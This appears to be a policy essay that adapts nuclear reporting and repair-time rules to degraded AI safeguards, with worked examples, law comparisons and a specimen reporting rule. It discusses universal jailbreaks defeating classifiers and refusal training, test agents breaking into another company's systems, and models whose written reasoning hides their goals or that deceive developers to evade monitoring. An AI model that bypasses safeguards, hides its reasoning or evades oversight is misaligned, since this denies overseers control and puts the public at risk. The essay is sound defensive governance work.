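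A bigger problem is that most of the harm may happen before the allowed time begins. At a nuclear plant, that time runs from the discovery of the fault. If a classifier gets worse just after its weekly test and the combined miss rate rises to 5%, about 56 extra requests get through before the next test, more than twice the budget. The three days allowed after discovery would bring the total to 80. A developer could test more often or deduct the estimated earlier misses from the budget, though the deduction would often leave nothing. Daily testing would reduce the worst case to about eight extra requests before discovery, if the test were large enough to detect the decline.

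### Why the number of attempts is uncertain

The allowed time is inversely proportional to N, which is probably the least certain number in the formula. Security analysts have the same problem elsewhere. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), from Sandia National Laboratories, refers to the "well-known difficulties of characterizing 'attack likelihood'" and looks for a measure of safety margin that depends less on that likelihood. It concludes that no working measure of margin against cyberattacks exists yet.

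Counting the requests that a classifier flags doesn't help much. Suppose the model also receives ten million harmless requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of them. The 200 or so real attempts are mixed in with 100,000 false alarms. If staff read a random sample of 1,000 flagged requests, they might find two real attempts. That result is consistent with about 24 to 720 real attempts a day, not counting those the classifier missed, so at a miss rate of 5% the allowed time could be anywhere from 20 hours to 25 days.

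Staff also have to guess at intent. The same question about a pathogen may come from a student or someone planning an attack. Two hundred attempts may come from 200 people trying once or four people trying 50 times each, and persistent attackers are more worrying.

N can also rise because the safeguard has failed. A broken generator doesn't make a grid failure more likely, so a plant can treat the two as roughly independent. But a published jailbreak gives people who had given up or never tried a reason to try. Suppose it brings 1,000 more harmful attempts a day and 80% of them succeed. The extra 800 answers a day would use up the budget of 24 in 43 minutes. No team could train and test a new classifier in that time, so the developer needs a measure that it can switch on at once.

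### Offline classifiers and less accurate ones

A classifier that has crashed or lost its connection to the traffic has failed outright, and the developer doesn't need statistics to establish this. If a known harmful request passes unflagged and the logs contain no score for it, the classifier is offline.

The response can also be automatic if the system withholds each answer until the classifier has scored it. A classifier failure then stops the service instead of removing the protection, which engineers call failing closed. A two-minute fault interrupts every user for two minutes, but a developer could reduce the disruption by running a second copy of the classifier or sending traffic to a weaker model in the meantime. Repair is usually simple, since staff can restart the classifier or return to the previous version and run a short test.

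With automatic protection of this kind, an offline classifier needs no allowed time. Refusal training may still stop many requests, but it tends to fail on the same prompts as the classifier, so it is not equivalent to the second generator that justifies a plant's 72-hour allowance.

A less accurate classifier still blocks most harmful requests, and switching it off would make matters worse. The developer has to estimate how far its accuracy has declined and then find out why, which may take days. A time limit based on a risk budget makes sense in this case, but not when a jailbreak reliably gets past every layer. The safeguards have then lost their function for anyone who knows the jailbreak, even if the average miss rate has hardly changed, and the nuclear rule would allow no calculated time.

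### Compensatory measures and their costs

The developer can widen the safety margin by lowering the score at which the classifier blocks a request. This is quick, but it wrongly blocks more requests from legitimate users. In the earlier bell-curve example, bringing recall back from 94% to 97% meant blocking 128,000 more harmless requests a day. Lowering the score works best when harmful requests have come to look slightly more innocent, and does little against a jailbreak that makes them look completely innocent.

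Fable 5 falls back to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, which still gives the user an answer, though perhaps a worse one. This fallback has a weakness when the classifier is degraded, because the classifier decides which requests to divert, and those it misses still reach Fable 5. While repairing the classifier, the developer would have to use a cruder rule, such as diverting every request that contains code.

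Diverting requests to a weaker model also works only if that model lacks the capability being withheld. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. Diverting those requests would therefore not have stopped the researchers from getting their results, though it would have limited what else the technique could unlock.

**Restricted access.** A developer can limit the riskiest functions to users it has vetted. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes doing this at launch, with advanced cybersecurity work initially open only to a group of testers. Everyone else loses the function, including unvetted security staff. If the developer hasn't vetted its users beforehand, it may have to cut off everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

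Staff can monitor more closely by reviewing more conversations, and they can close accounts faster. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring the company's own training runs and tests uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. The figure for customer traffic could be quite different. Closer monitoring also means that more people or programs read private conversations.

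Suspending the model stops all misuse of it and all legitimate use, but a suspension can be partial. After agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the workloads one at a time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* reports that the company also paused the parts of its work on the Astra model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

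Nuclear plants reschedule other maintenance so that they don't take a second item out of service while the first is under repair. With very little effort, an AI developer could likewise freeze changes to refusal training, monitoring and the system prompt while a classifier is degraded.

A measure that works also extends the allowed time. Suppose the miss rate is 5%, and after one day the developer tightens the classifier, which lowers the rate to 2%. The first day used 8 of the 24 requests in the budget. At two extra requests a day, the remaining 16 last another eight days, so the developer has nine days instead of three. The developer should get credit for the extra days only after measuring the new rate. Similarly, when a plant's risk calculation relies on staff taking some action, the NRC requires the action to be in the plant's procedures and the calculation to allow for human error.

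### Time limits that developers have stated

OpenAI gave the most specific limit in its statement of 18 August 2026. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting concerning activity. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can "conclusively determine" within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

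The rule applies to reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for OpenAI's own models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and to all use of Astra with tools. It doesn't cover customers who jailbreak a released model. It is less binding than a licence condition, because OpenAI "aims" to meet the first limit and "expects" staff to meet the second.

The rule still sets a default action for when the facts remain unclear, which most AI policies lack. The activity stops unless the teams can prove that the alert is false. In the invented example, an hour at a miss rate of 100% would let through about eight extra requests, a third of the budget, so limits of this length would be short enough for most failures.

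The time limit on a degraded safeguard starts only when the monitoring system detects a problem. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests one way the system could miss one. The system relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found doesn't always reflect the model's real goals. OpenAI told reporters that it had designed its training to reduce this risk.

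Anthropic has promised that for the most severe class of jailbreaks it will "immediately begin deploying preliminary mitigations upon confirmation of severity", and it is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. The promise is useful, but it sets no limit on how long confirmation may take, which could be most of the delay in a disputed case like Fable 5's. Anthropic could fix this by adopting OpenAI's default and treating a credible report as severe unless staff show otherwise within a set number of hours.

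### Repair times and whether patches hold

Fable 5 gives a rough idea of how long a repair can take. Anthropic announced the new classifier three weeks after releasing the model, so the repair took at most three weeks. Training the classifier may have taken much less time, because the same period included a review with the government. OpenAI's repairs to its research systems were a different kind of work but also took weeks, and a significant number of workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

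If a repair took three weeks and eight extra requests got through each day, the total would be 168, seven times the illustrative budget. Unless developers can repair safeguards much faster than that, the allowed time will mostly serve as a deadline for putting a strong compensatory measure in place. Once that measure is in place, the full repair can take as long as it needs.

A quick patch may also stop working, because an attacker can vary the technique it blocks. The FAR.AI study by Timm and colleagues gives some indirect evidence of this, since adapted versions of published jailbreaks still worked on two of the four models described earlier. The study didn't test models before and after particular patches, so it can't show how long a typical patch lasts.

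The repair should therefore end when the developer has shown that the patch works, which may be well after it goes live. Just as a generator is tested after maintenance, a patched classifier could be tested on independent variants of the jailbreak. It would need to catch 299 out of 299 to show 99% recall on variants of that kind. The developer should also run the harmless test set, since a patch can raise the false positive rate, as Anthropic's did.

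### The harm from withdrawing a model

The strictest rule would suspend a model whenever its safeguards are seriously degraded, but suspension also does harm. Hospitals and programmers may depend on the model, and security teams that use it to find and patch flaws would lose it while attackers may have other tools. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when Anthropic suspended it, so few people could have come to rely on it. Withdrawing a model that companies had built into their products over a year would be much more disruptive.

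Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff claimed that one benefit of calculated times was avoiding unnecessary shutdowns and the plant disturbances they cause.

If a strict rule automatically took a model offline whenever a jailbreak was published, a competitor or a prankster could cause an outage by posting one. Developers would also have even more reason to rate jailbreaks as minor.

A developer can meet much of this objection by preparing a fallback model. If a weaker model can do 90% of the work nearly as well, switching to it disrupts users far less than losing the service, and the developer has less reason to deny a problem. The fallback needs spare computing capacity, and customers need to have tested their products on it beforehand. Its safeguards also need their own tests, since a jailbreak for the main model may work on the fallback too. A fallback is little help for the few tasks that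 only the strongest model can do, and vetted access is probably the better option for those.

### An illustrative set of limits

Because estimates of N are poor, fixed time limits are a better starting point than calculating a limit for each incident. The table uses the conditions defined earlier and the invented budget of 24 extra requests. No developer or regulator has adopted these limits.

| Condition | Compensatory measure due | Repair due |
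|---|---|---|
| Classifier offline | At once, automatically | Before normal service resumes |
| Seriously degraded | Within one hour of a credible report, unless the developer shows it is false | Before normal service resumes |
| Degraded | Within 8 hours | Within 4 days, then switch to the fallback |
| Operable with a defect | None | Within 30 days |

The four-day limit is based on the upper end of the degraded range, a combined miss rate of 3.5%. At that rate, five extra requests get through each day and the budget lasts 4.8 days. A tenth of the budget lasts about 11 hours, so allowing 8 hours for the first measure leaves some room. The one-hour limit is slightly too long for the surge example, in which the budget ran out after 43 minutes, but a much shorter limit would leave staff no time to check whether the report is genuine. If the model turned out to receive 2,000 harmful attempts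 a day instead of 200, the budget would last about 11.5 hours at 3.5%, and the developer would have to shorten the four-day limit.

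## Wording a reporting rule for degraded safeguards

A reporting rule determines when a developer must tell a regulator that its safeguards have weakened, in addition to repairing them by a deadline. US nuclear plants have worked under such rules since 1983. AI developers now face incident reporting rules in three US states and under an EU code, but nearly all of the wording concerns harm that has already happened.

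### What three state laws count as an incident

Illinois became the third state, after California and New York, to pass a safety law for the most capable AI models. All three laws use the same core template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing. Each requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means any of four events:

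- someone gains access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

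Only the deception clause can apply before anyone suffers harm, and it doesn't cover jailbreaks, in which a user deceives the model. Suppose a developer discovers that its classifier has missed half of all weapons requests for a month. Unless harm has followed, the developer has no incident to report in any of the three states.

The definition of catastrophic risk narrows the duty further. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archive copy of the act, requires the risk to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaped control, or committed a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal used a jailbroken model to write exploits and then ran the attack personally, the attack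 would probably fall outside the definition even if it caused more than a billion dollars of damage.

The laws are stricter than the industry's severity scales in how they treat information available elsewhere. They exclude information only if anyone can find it in similar form from a source other than another general-purpose AI model. A jailbreak could therefore rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, because weaker AI models offer the same help, and still contribute to a catastrophic risk as the laws define it.

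These laws could also cover a weakened safeguard indirectly, because large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a framework included a limit on the miss rate and a duty to report breaches, a developer that ignored them would break the law even if nobody came to harm. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the Assembly's version of the amending bill, sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In Illinois, independent auditors will check compliance every year from 2028. But the laws require thresholds only for dangerous capabilities, not for safeguards, and developers have a good reason not to set a miss-rate limit for themselves, since they could be penalized for breaking it.

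New York has the easiest way to close the gap. The act lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements that serve safety and transparency. Its list of examples omits degraded safeguards but is open-ended, so the office could probably add a rule for them without a new law.

### The EU code and Anthropic's promise

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) covers incident reporting. The code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

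The Code's reporting deadlines depend on what has gone wrong. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two days when a model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough. The disruption itself must still have happened. A developer could perhaps read "cybersecurity breach" to include a jailbreak, though the term more naturally means a break-in to a computer system.

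So the code apparently doesn't require a report on a weakened safeguard before harm occurs. This is less certain than for the state laws, because Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the code leaves open.

| Rules | Is a weakened safeguard reportable before harm? | Main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No, unless the model deceived its developer | 15 days from discovery |
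| New York, RAISE Act | The same, though the state office may add duties | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | 72 hours from a reasonable belief |
| EU code of practice | Apparently not | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The European Commission wants developers to keep records before an incident because, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains, the early signs are scattered and easily lost by the time a developer learns of the incident. A developer that follows this advice may have good evidence that a classifier is failing but no duty to report it to anyone.

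Companies' reporting promises also used to depend on capability. In its 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to share information if a model reached a critical capability level and posed an "unmitigated and material risk". That wording could cover a failed safeguard, but "aim" is a weak commitment. The institute found no comparable promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

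When the US government lifted its controls on Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic promised to investigate "significant jailbreaks or misuse patterns" quickly, notify "appropriate government counterparts", and share the new safeguards it builds in response for independent testing. This commitment is closer to a rule on degraded safeguards than anything in the four texts above, because it applies even if no harm has occurred.

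The promise leaves most of its terms undefined. Anthropic published its draft severity criteria in the same announcement but did not say which level counts as significant. It also did not set a deadline or name an agency. It didn't mention falls in measured performance, so the promise would seem not to cover a classifier whose miss rate tripled without a known jailbreak.

The Amazon jailbreak shows how much depends on the word "significant". Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor, so by its own reading it might not have had to tell the government about the finding that led to Fable 5's suspension.

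### How the NRC narrowed its rule on degraded equipment

The NRC has faced the same drafting problem for decades, and plant operators have usually pressed for fewer reports. In 1992 the agency asked for comments on new reporting guidelines, and Schrock (1992) replied for the operator of the Kewaunee plant in Wisconsin in *Comments on NUREG 1022 Rev. 1 (Draft)*. He accepted that the draft would probably make reporting more consistent, but objected that it lowered the reporting threshold and "will obscure events of safety significance" among events with no effect on safety.

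An operator has an obvious interest in saying this, but the arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose ten AI developers each run a weekly test with a 5% false alarm rate and report every alarm. The regulator would receive about 26 false reports a year. If the developers also reported two real failures, those would make up about 7% of the reports.

Schrock also wanted "potentially" removed because the rule covered conditions that actually result in serious degradation. He asked the NRC to define "significant", and to define "expected" or replace it with "allowable". For AI safeguards, "allowable" is the better word because everyone expects jailbreaks, whereas somebody has to set an allowable miss rate in advance.

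He also objected that the draft would have made some events reportable because staff had taken precautions, which he argued would discourage staff from taking them. An AI rule could easily make the same mistake. If tightening a classifier or switching to a fallback model triggered a report, some developers would wait longer before doing either.

In 1999 the NRC proposed a criterion very close to the one AI regulators would need. It planned to drop the requirement to report whenever a plant was outside its design basis (roughly, the conditions its designers had planned for), because many such reports had little safety significance. To keep the important ones, it proposed requiring plants to report any component whose ability to perform its safety function was "significantly degraded", if the problem could reasonably be expected to affect similar components in the plant.

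According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the agency received 27 comment letters, 24 of them from plant licensees, and most commenters strongly objected to the new criterion. They thought that other criteria already covered the serious cases and that the new one would produce many reports of little importance and require plants to screen every failure of a single component. They also expected people to interpret "significantly degraded" differently, even though the NRC had defined it with examples of reportable and non-reportable events.

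The NRC kept the idea but changed the test. Under the final rule, a plant must report any single cause that could have prevented two or more trains or channels (separate sets of equipment) in different systems from performing a safety function. The plant no longer has to decide how degraded each component is. Travers (2000) recommended the change in a staff paper, *Rulemaking to Modify the Event Reporting Requirements for Power Reactors*. He expected fewer reports overall and argued that such a cause may need attention at other plants as well as the one that found it.

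This version suits AI better than the one operators rejected. A jailbreak that gets past both the classifier and the refusal training is a single cause that defeats two layers, and it may also work on other companies' models. A regulator could require a report on such a jailbreak without requiring one each time a classifier's performance drops slightly.

The final rule also has two exclusions, and AI regulators should be wary of both. One covers normal and expected wear, and "expected" has the problem Schrock identified. The other covers a dependency that several sets of equipment share as a natural result of the approved plant design. Two AI layers often fail on the same prompt, and a developer could call that a natural result of the design, which would exclude the most important reports. A nuclear regulator has at least reviewed the plant's design and its shared dependencies beforehand.

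### When the reporting clock starts

A nuclear plant has eight hours to report a seriously degraded barrier, but staff often need longer to find out whether it is seriously degraded. Some plants reported first, investigated afterwards, and then retracted the report. When the NRC revised its guidance in 2024, partly in response to an industry petition, it studied retracted reports. It concluded that counting the eight hours from when a condition occurs could lead to more retractions and place "an unwarranted burden" on both the plants and the NRC.

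The guidance therefore defines "discovery" of an obvious serious degradation as the moment it occurs or someone finds it. If staff need further evaluation to tell whether a safeguard is seriously degraded, discovery is the moment they complete the evaluation that confirms it.

The NRC illustrates this with the fuel-sipping case described earlier. The plant notified the agency after testing the 12 suspect assemblies only once. Under the 2024 definition, the clock would not have started then, because nobody yet knew whether the fuel was seriously degraded. It would have started only if further tests had confirmed serious degradation. Those tests showed that the fuel was not seriously degraded, so the plant would never have had to send a notice.

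The definition prevents needless reports, but it also lets a slow evaluation postpone the deadline. The NRC asks plants to match the evaluation to the potential safety significance of the problem and sets no maximum time. New York and Illinois start their 72-hour clocks earlier, when the developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. New York's clock can also start with a formal determination. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents the shorter deadline as an improvement on California's 15 days, but when a deadline's clock starts can matter as much as how long it runs.

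Suppose a researcher reports a universal jailbreak at 9 a.m. on Monday. By 3 p.m., the developer has reproduced it on several tasks and reasonably believes it is serious. The developer finishes a full evaluation at noon the following Monday. If these rules applied to jailbreaks, the 72-hour rule would require a report by 3 p.m. on Thursday, and the NRC's eight-hour rule would require one by 8 p.m. the following Monday, more than four days later.

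For AI, early notices that sometimes prove wrong are probably better than late ones, because a jailbreak can spread within hours. The developer should mark the notice as provisional and should be able to withdraw it without penalty.

The reporting deadline should depend on what the regulator would do with the report. Travers justified the eight-hour limit by saying that the NRC might need to act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection. An AI regulator that could test the jailbreak on other models and warn their developers would have a similar reason to want notice within a day. If the regulator would only file the report, 15 days would be enough.

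Plants also have to report a serious degradation that is already over, if it occurred no more than three years before it was discovered. AI rules need the same provision. Without it, a developer that patched a classifier on Tuesday and learned on Friday how bad the fault had been would not have to report it.

### Three forms of rule

A regulator could require a report when a measured value passes a limit. It could instead write a general standard such as "seriously degraded" and explain it with worked examples, as the NRC does. Or, instead of tying reports to a trigger, it could have developers submit or publish their test results on a schedule.

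| | Numerical trigger | General standard with examples | Regular results, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | High, if the rule also names the test | Low for new kinds of failure | High on what to send, low on what counts as bad |
| Gaming | Choose an easy test or a generous limit | Argue that a case is unlike every example | Choose flattering measures, or change them between editions |
| Burden | Low for developers that already test, plus false alarms | Staff must judge every unusual case | Steady and predictable |
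| New models | Test and limit both need review | Examples can change while the rule stays | Comparable only if old and new models take the same test |

Staff can apply a numerical trigger at any hour without legal advice, which is a great advantage. But it misses the most dangerous case, a new jailbreak that isn't in the test set. A tight limit also makes gaming worse, because a developer at 3.4% under a limit of 3.5% has a strong incentive not to look for harder test questions.

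A general standard can cover failures that nobody has thought of yet, and it is easy to update. In 2024 the NRC rewrote its examples without revising the rule itself, which would have taken longer. But examples work best when readers already agree on most of the background. Nuclear engineers had codes, permitted leak rates and decades of event reports, and they still called "significantly degraded" unclear in 1999. An AI regulator would have to start with largely invented examples and replace them as real cases came in.

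Reporting safeguard test results regularly would avoid arguments about thresholds and show over time which limits make sense. The state laws already require large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of a model. Extending those summaries to safeguard tests would be a modest change. However, a quarterly summary could reach the regulator 12 weeks after a jailbreak had spread. Publishing the results could also show attackers which domain has the weakest safeguards, so the detailed figures should probably go to the regulator in confidence.

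No single form of rule is good enough, but the forms combine fairly well. The legal duty could be a general standard, with a numerical limit as one way of meeting it and a description of a serious jailbreak as another. Quarterly results would let the regulator see whether the developer had set the limit sensibly.

### A specimen rule

The sample rule below follows that plan for the cyber safeguards of an invented model. The safeguards have a combined miss rate of 1% at launch, and the reporting limit is 3.5%, where "seriously degraded" begins on the earlier three-level scale. The numbers are illustrative, and no regulator or developer has proposed this wording.

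| Part | Specimen wording |
|---|---|
| Function | The safeguards withhold working help with prohibited and high-risk cyber tasks from users without vetted access, under the attacks in List A, version 1. |
| Test | Each week the developer draws 1,000 harmful requests from a protected bank, sends them through the live system, and counts those that get past every layer. |
| Limit | The safeguards are seriously degraded if the combined miss rate exceeds 3.5%. |
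| Confidence | A count of 46 or more exceeds the limit. After a count of 36 to 45, the developer tests 2,000 more requests within three days, and the overall rate decides. |
| Severity route | Whatever the test result, the safeguards are seriously degraded if one jailbreak, on List A or not, gives expert-level help across many of these tasks, or a single output that could cause severe harm by itself. |
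| Clock | The developer notifies the regulator within 24 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that the safeguards are or were seriously degraded at any time in the past year. It also notifies within 72 hours of any credible report of such a condition that it has not shown to be false. A written report follows within 30 days. |
| Exclusions | The developer need not report a fault in one layer while the combined rate stays within the limit, help that the tools on List B already give, or a precaution it has taken. |

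List B is the fixed baseline of comparison tools proposed earlier. The regulator should approve both lists and the request bank, because a developer that controlled all three could weaken every other line of the rule.

The count of 46 misses allows for chance. If the true miss rate were exactly 3.5%, a weekly test would produce 46 or more misses only about 4% of the time. A safeguard still at its launch rate would average 10 misses and almost never reach 36, so it should hardly ever trigger a report. These figures assume independent requests, so a test with many prompts from one template would need a different count.

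A smaller weekly test would be easier for a small developer, but it would leave more results in the uncertain range and lead to more retests.

### Three invented cases

A small drop in a safeguard's measured performance can be test noise. Suppose the test finds 14 misses one week instead of the usual 10. An unchanged safeguard would produce 14 or more misses in about 13% of weeks. The count is far below the reporting threshold of 36, so the developer files no report that week and saves the figure for its quarterly results. If the rule required a report whenever misses rose above the launch average, the developer would have to file one that week, and in about 42% of weeks when nothing was wrong. A run of weeks with high counts would still be a reason to investigate.

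**A clear drop in one of two layers.** At launch, the classifier missed 30 of 1,000 requests, and a third of those also got past the refusal training, leaving 10 combined misses. After an update, the classifier missed 60. Chance can't plausibly explain an increase that large, so the classifier is worse.

If a third of the 60 still get past the refusal training, the combined count is 20, or 2%. The safeguards are degraded and the repair deadlines apply, but the developer doesn't have to notify the regulator. This resembles a nuclear plant with one generator out and the other working.

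Now suppose all 30 of the newly missed requests also get past the refusal training. The combined count is 40, or 4%, which is above the limit but within the uncertain range. The developer tests another 2,000 requests. If the rate holds, it has 120 misses in 3,000 and must report within 24 hours. The classifier's figures are identical in both versions, so a rule based only on them would give the same result.

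The milder version may be worth reporting too, because the remaining AI layer offers less assurance than a second generator does, and a regulator might want to know that half the protection has weakened. But a duty to report every fault in a layer would bring back the burden that operators objected to in 1999. Including separate counts for each layer in the quarterly results is a reasonable compromise.

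**A universal jailbreak with unchanged recall.** On Monday morning, a researcher confidentially reports a technique that makes the model write working exploits for many kinds of software. The technique isn't in the request bank, so the weekly test still finds 10 combined misses and classifier recall is still 97%, so the numerical limit isn't crossed. By 3 p.m., staff have reproduced the jailbreak on a range of tasks that the tools on List B can't do. The severity route therefore applies, and the notice is due by 3 p.m. on Tuesday, even though only one person outside the company knows the technique. None of the three state laws would require a report at this stage.

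The developer may dispute the finding, as Anthropic did with the Amazon jailbreak, and argue that weaker models give the same help. It then has 72 hours to show this, using harder tasks than those in the researcher's report. If it can't, it must notify the regulator and may withdraw the notice later. In June 2026, this rule would have forced Anthropic either to prove its case quickly or to tell the government itself. The rule might not have prevented the suspension, because the export order came only three days after the model's release.
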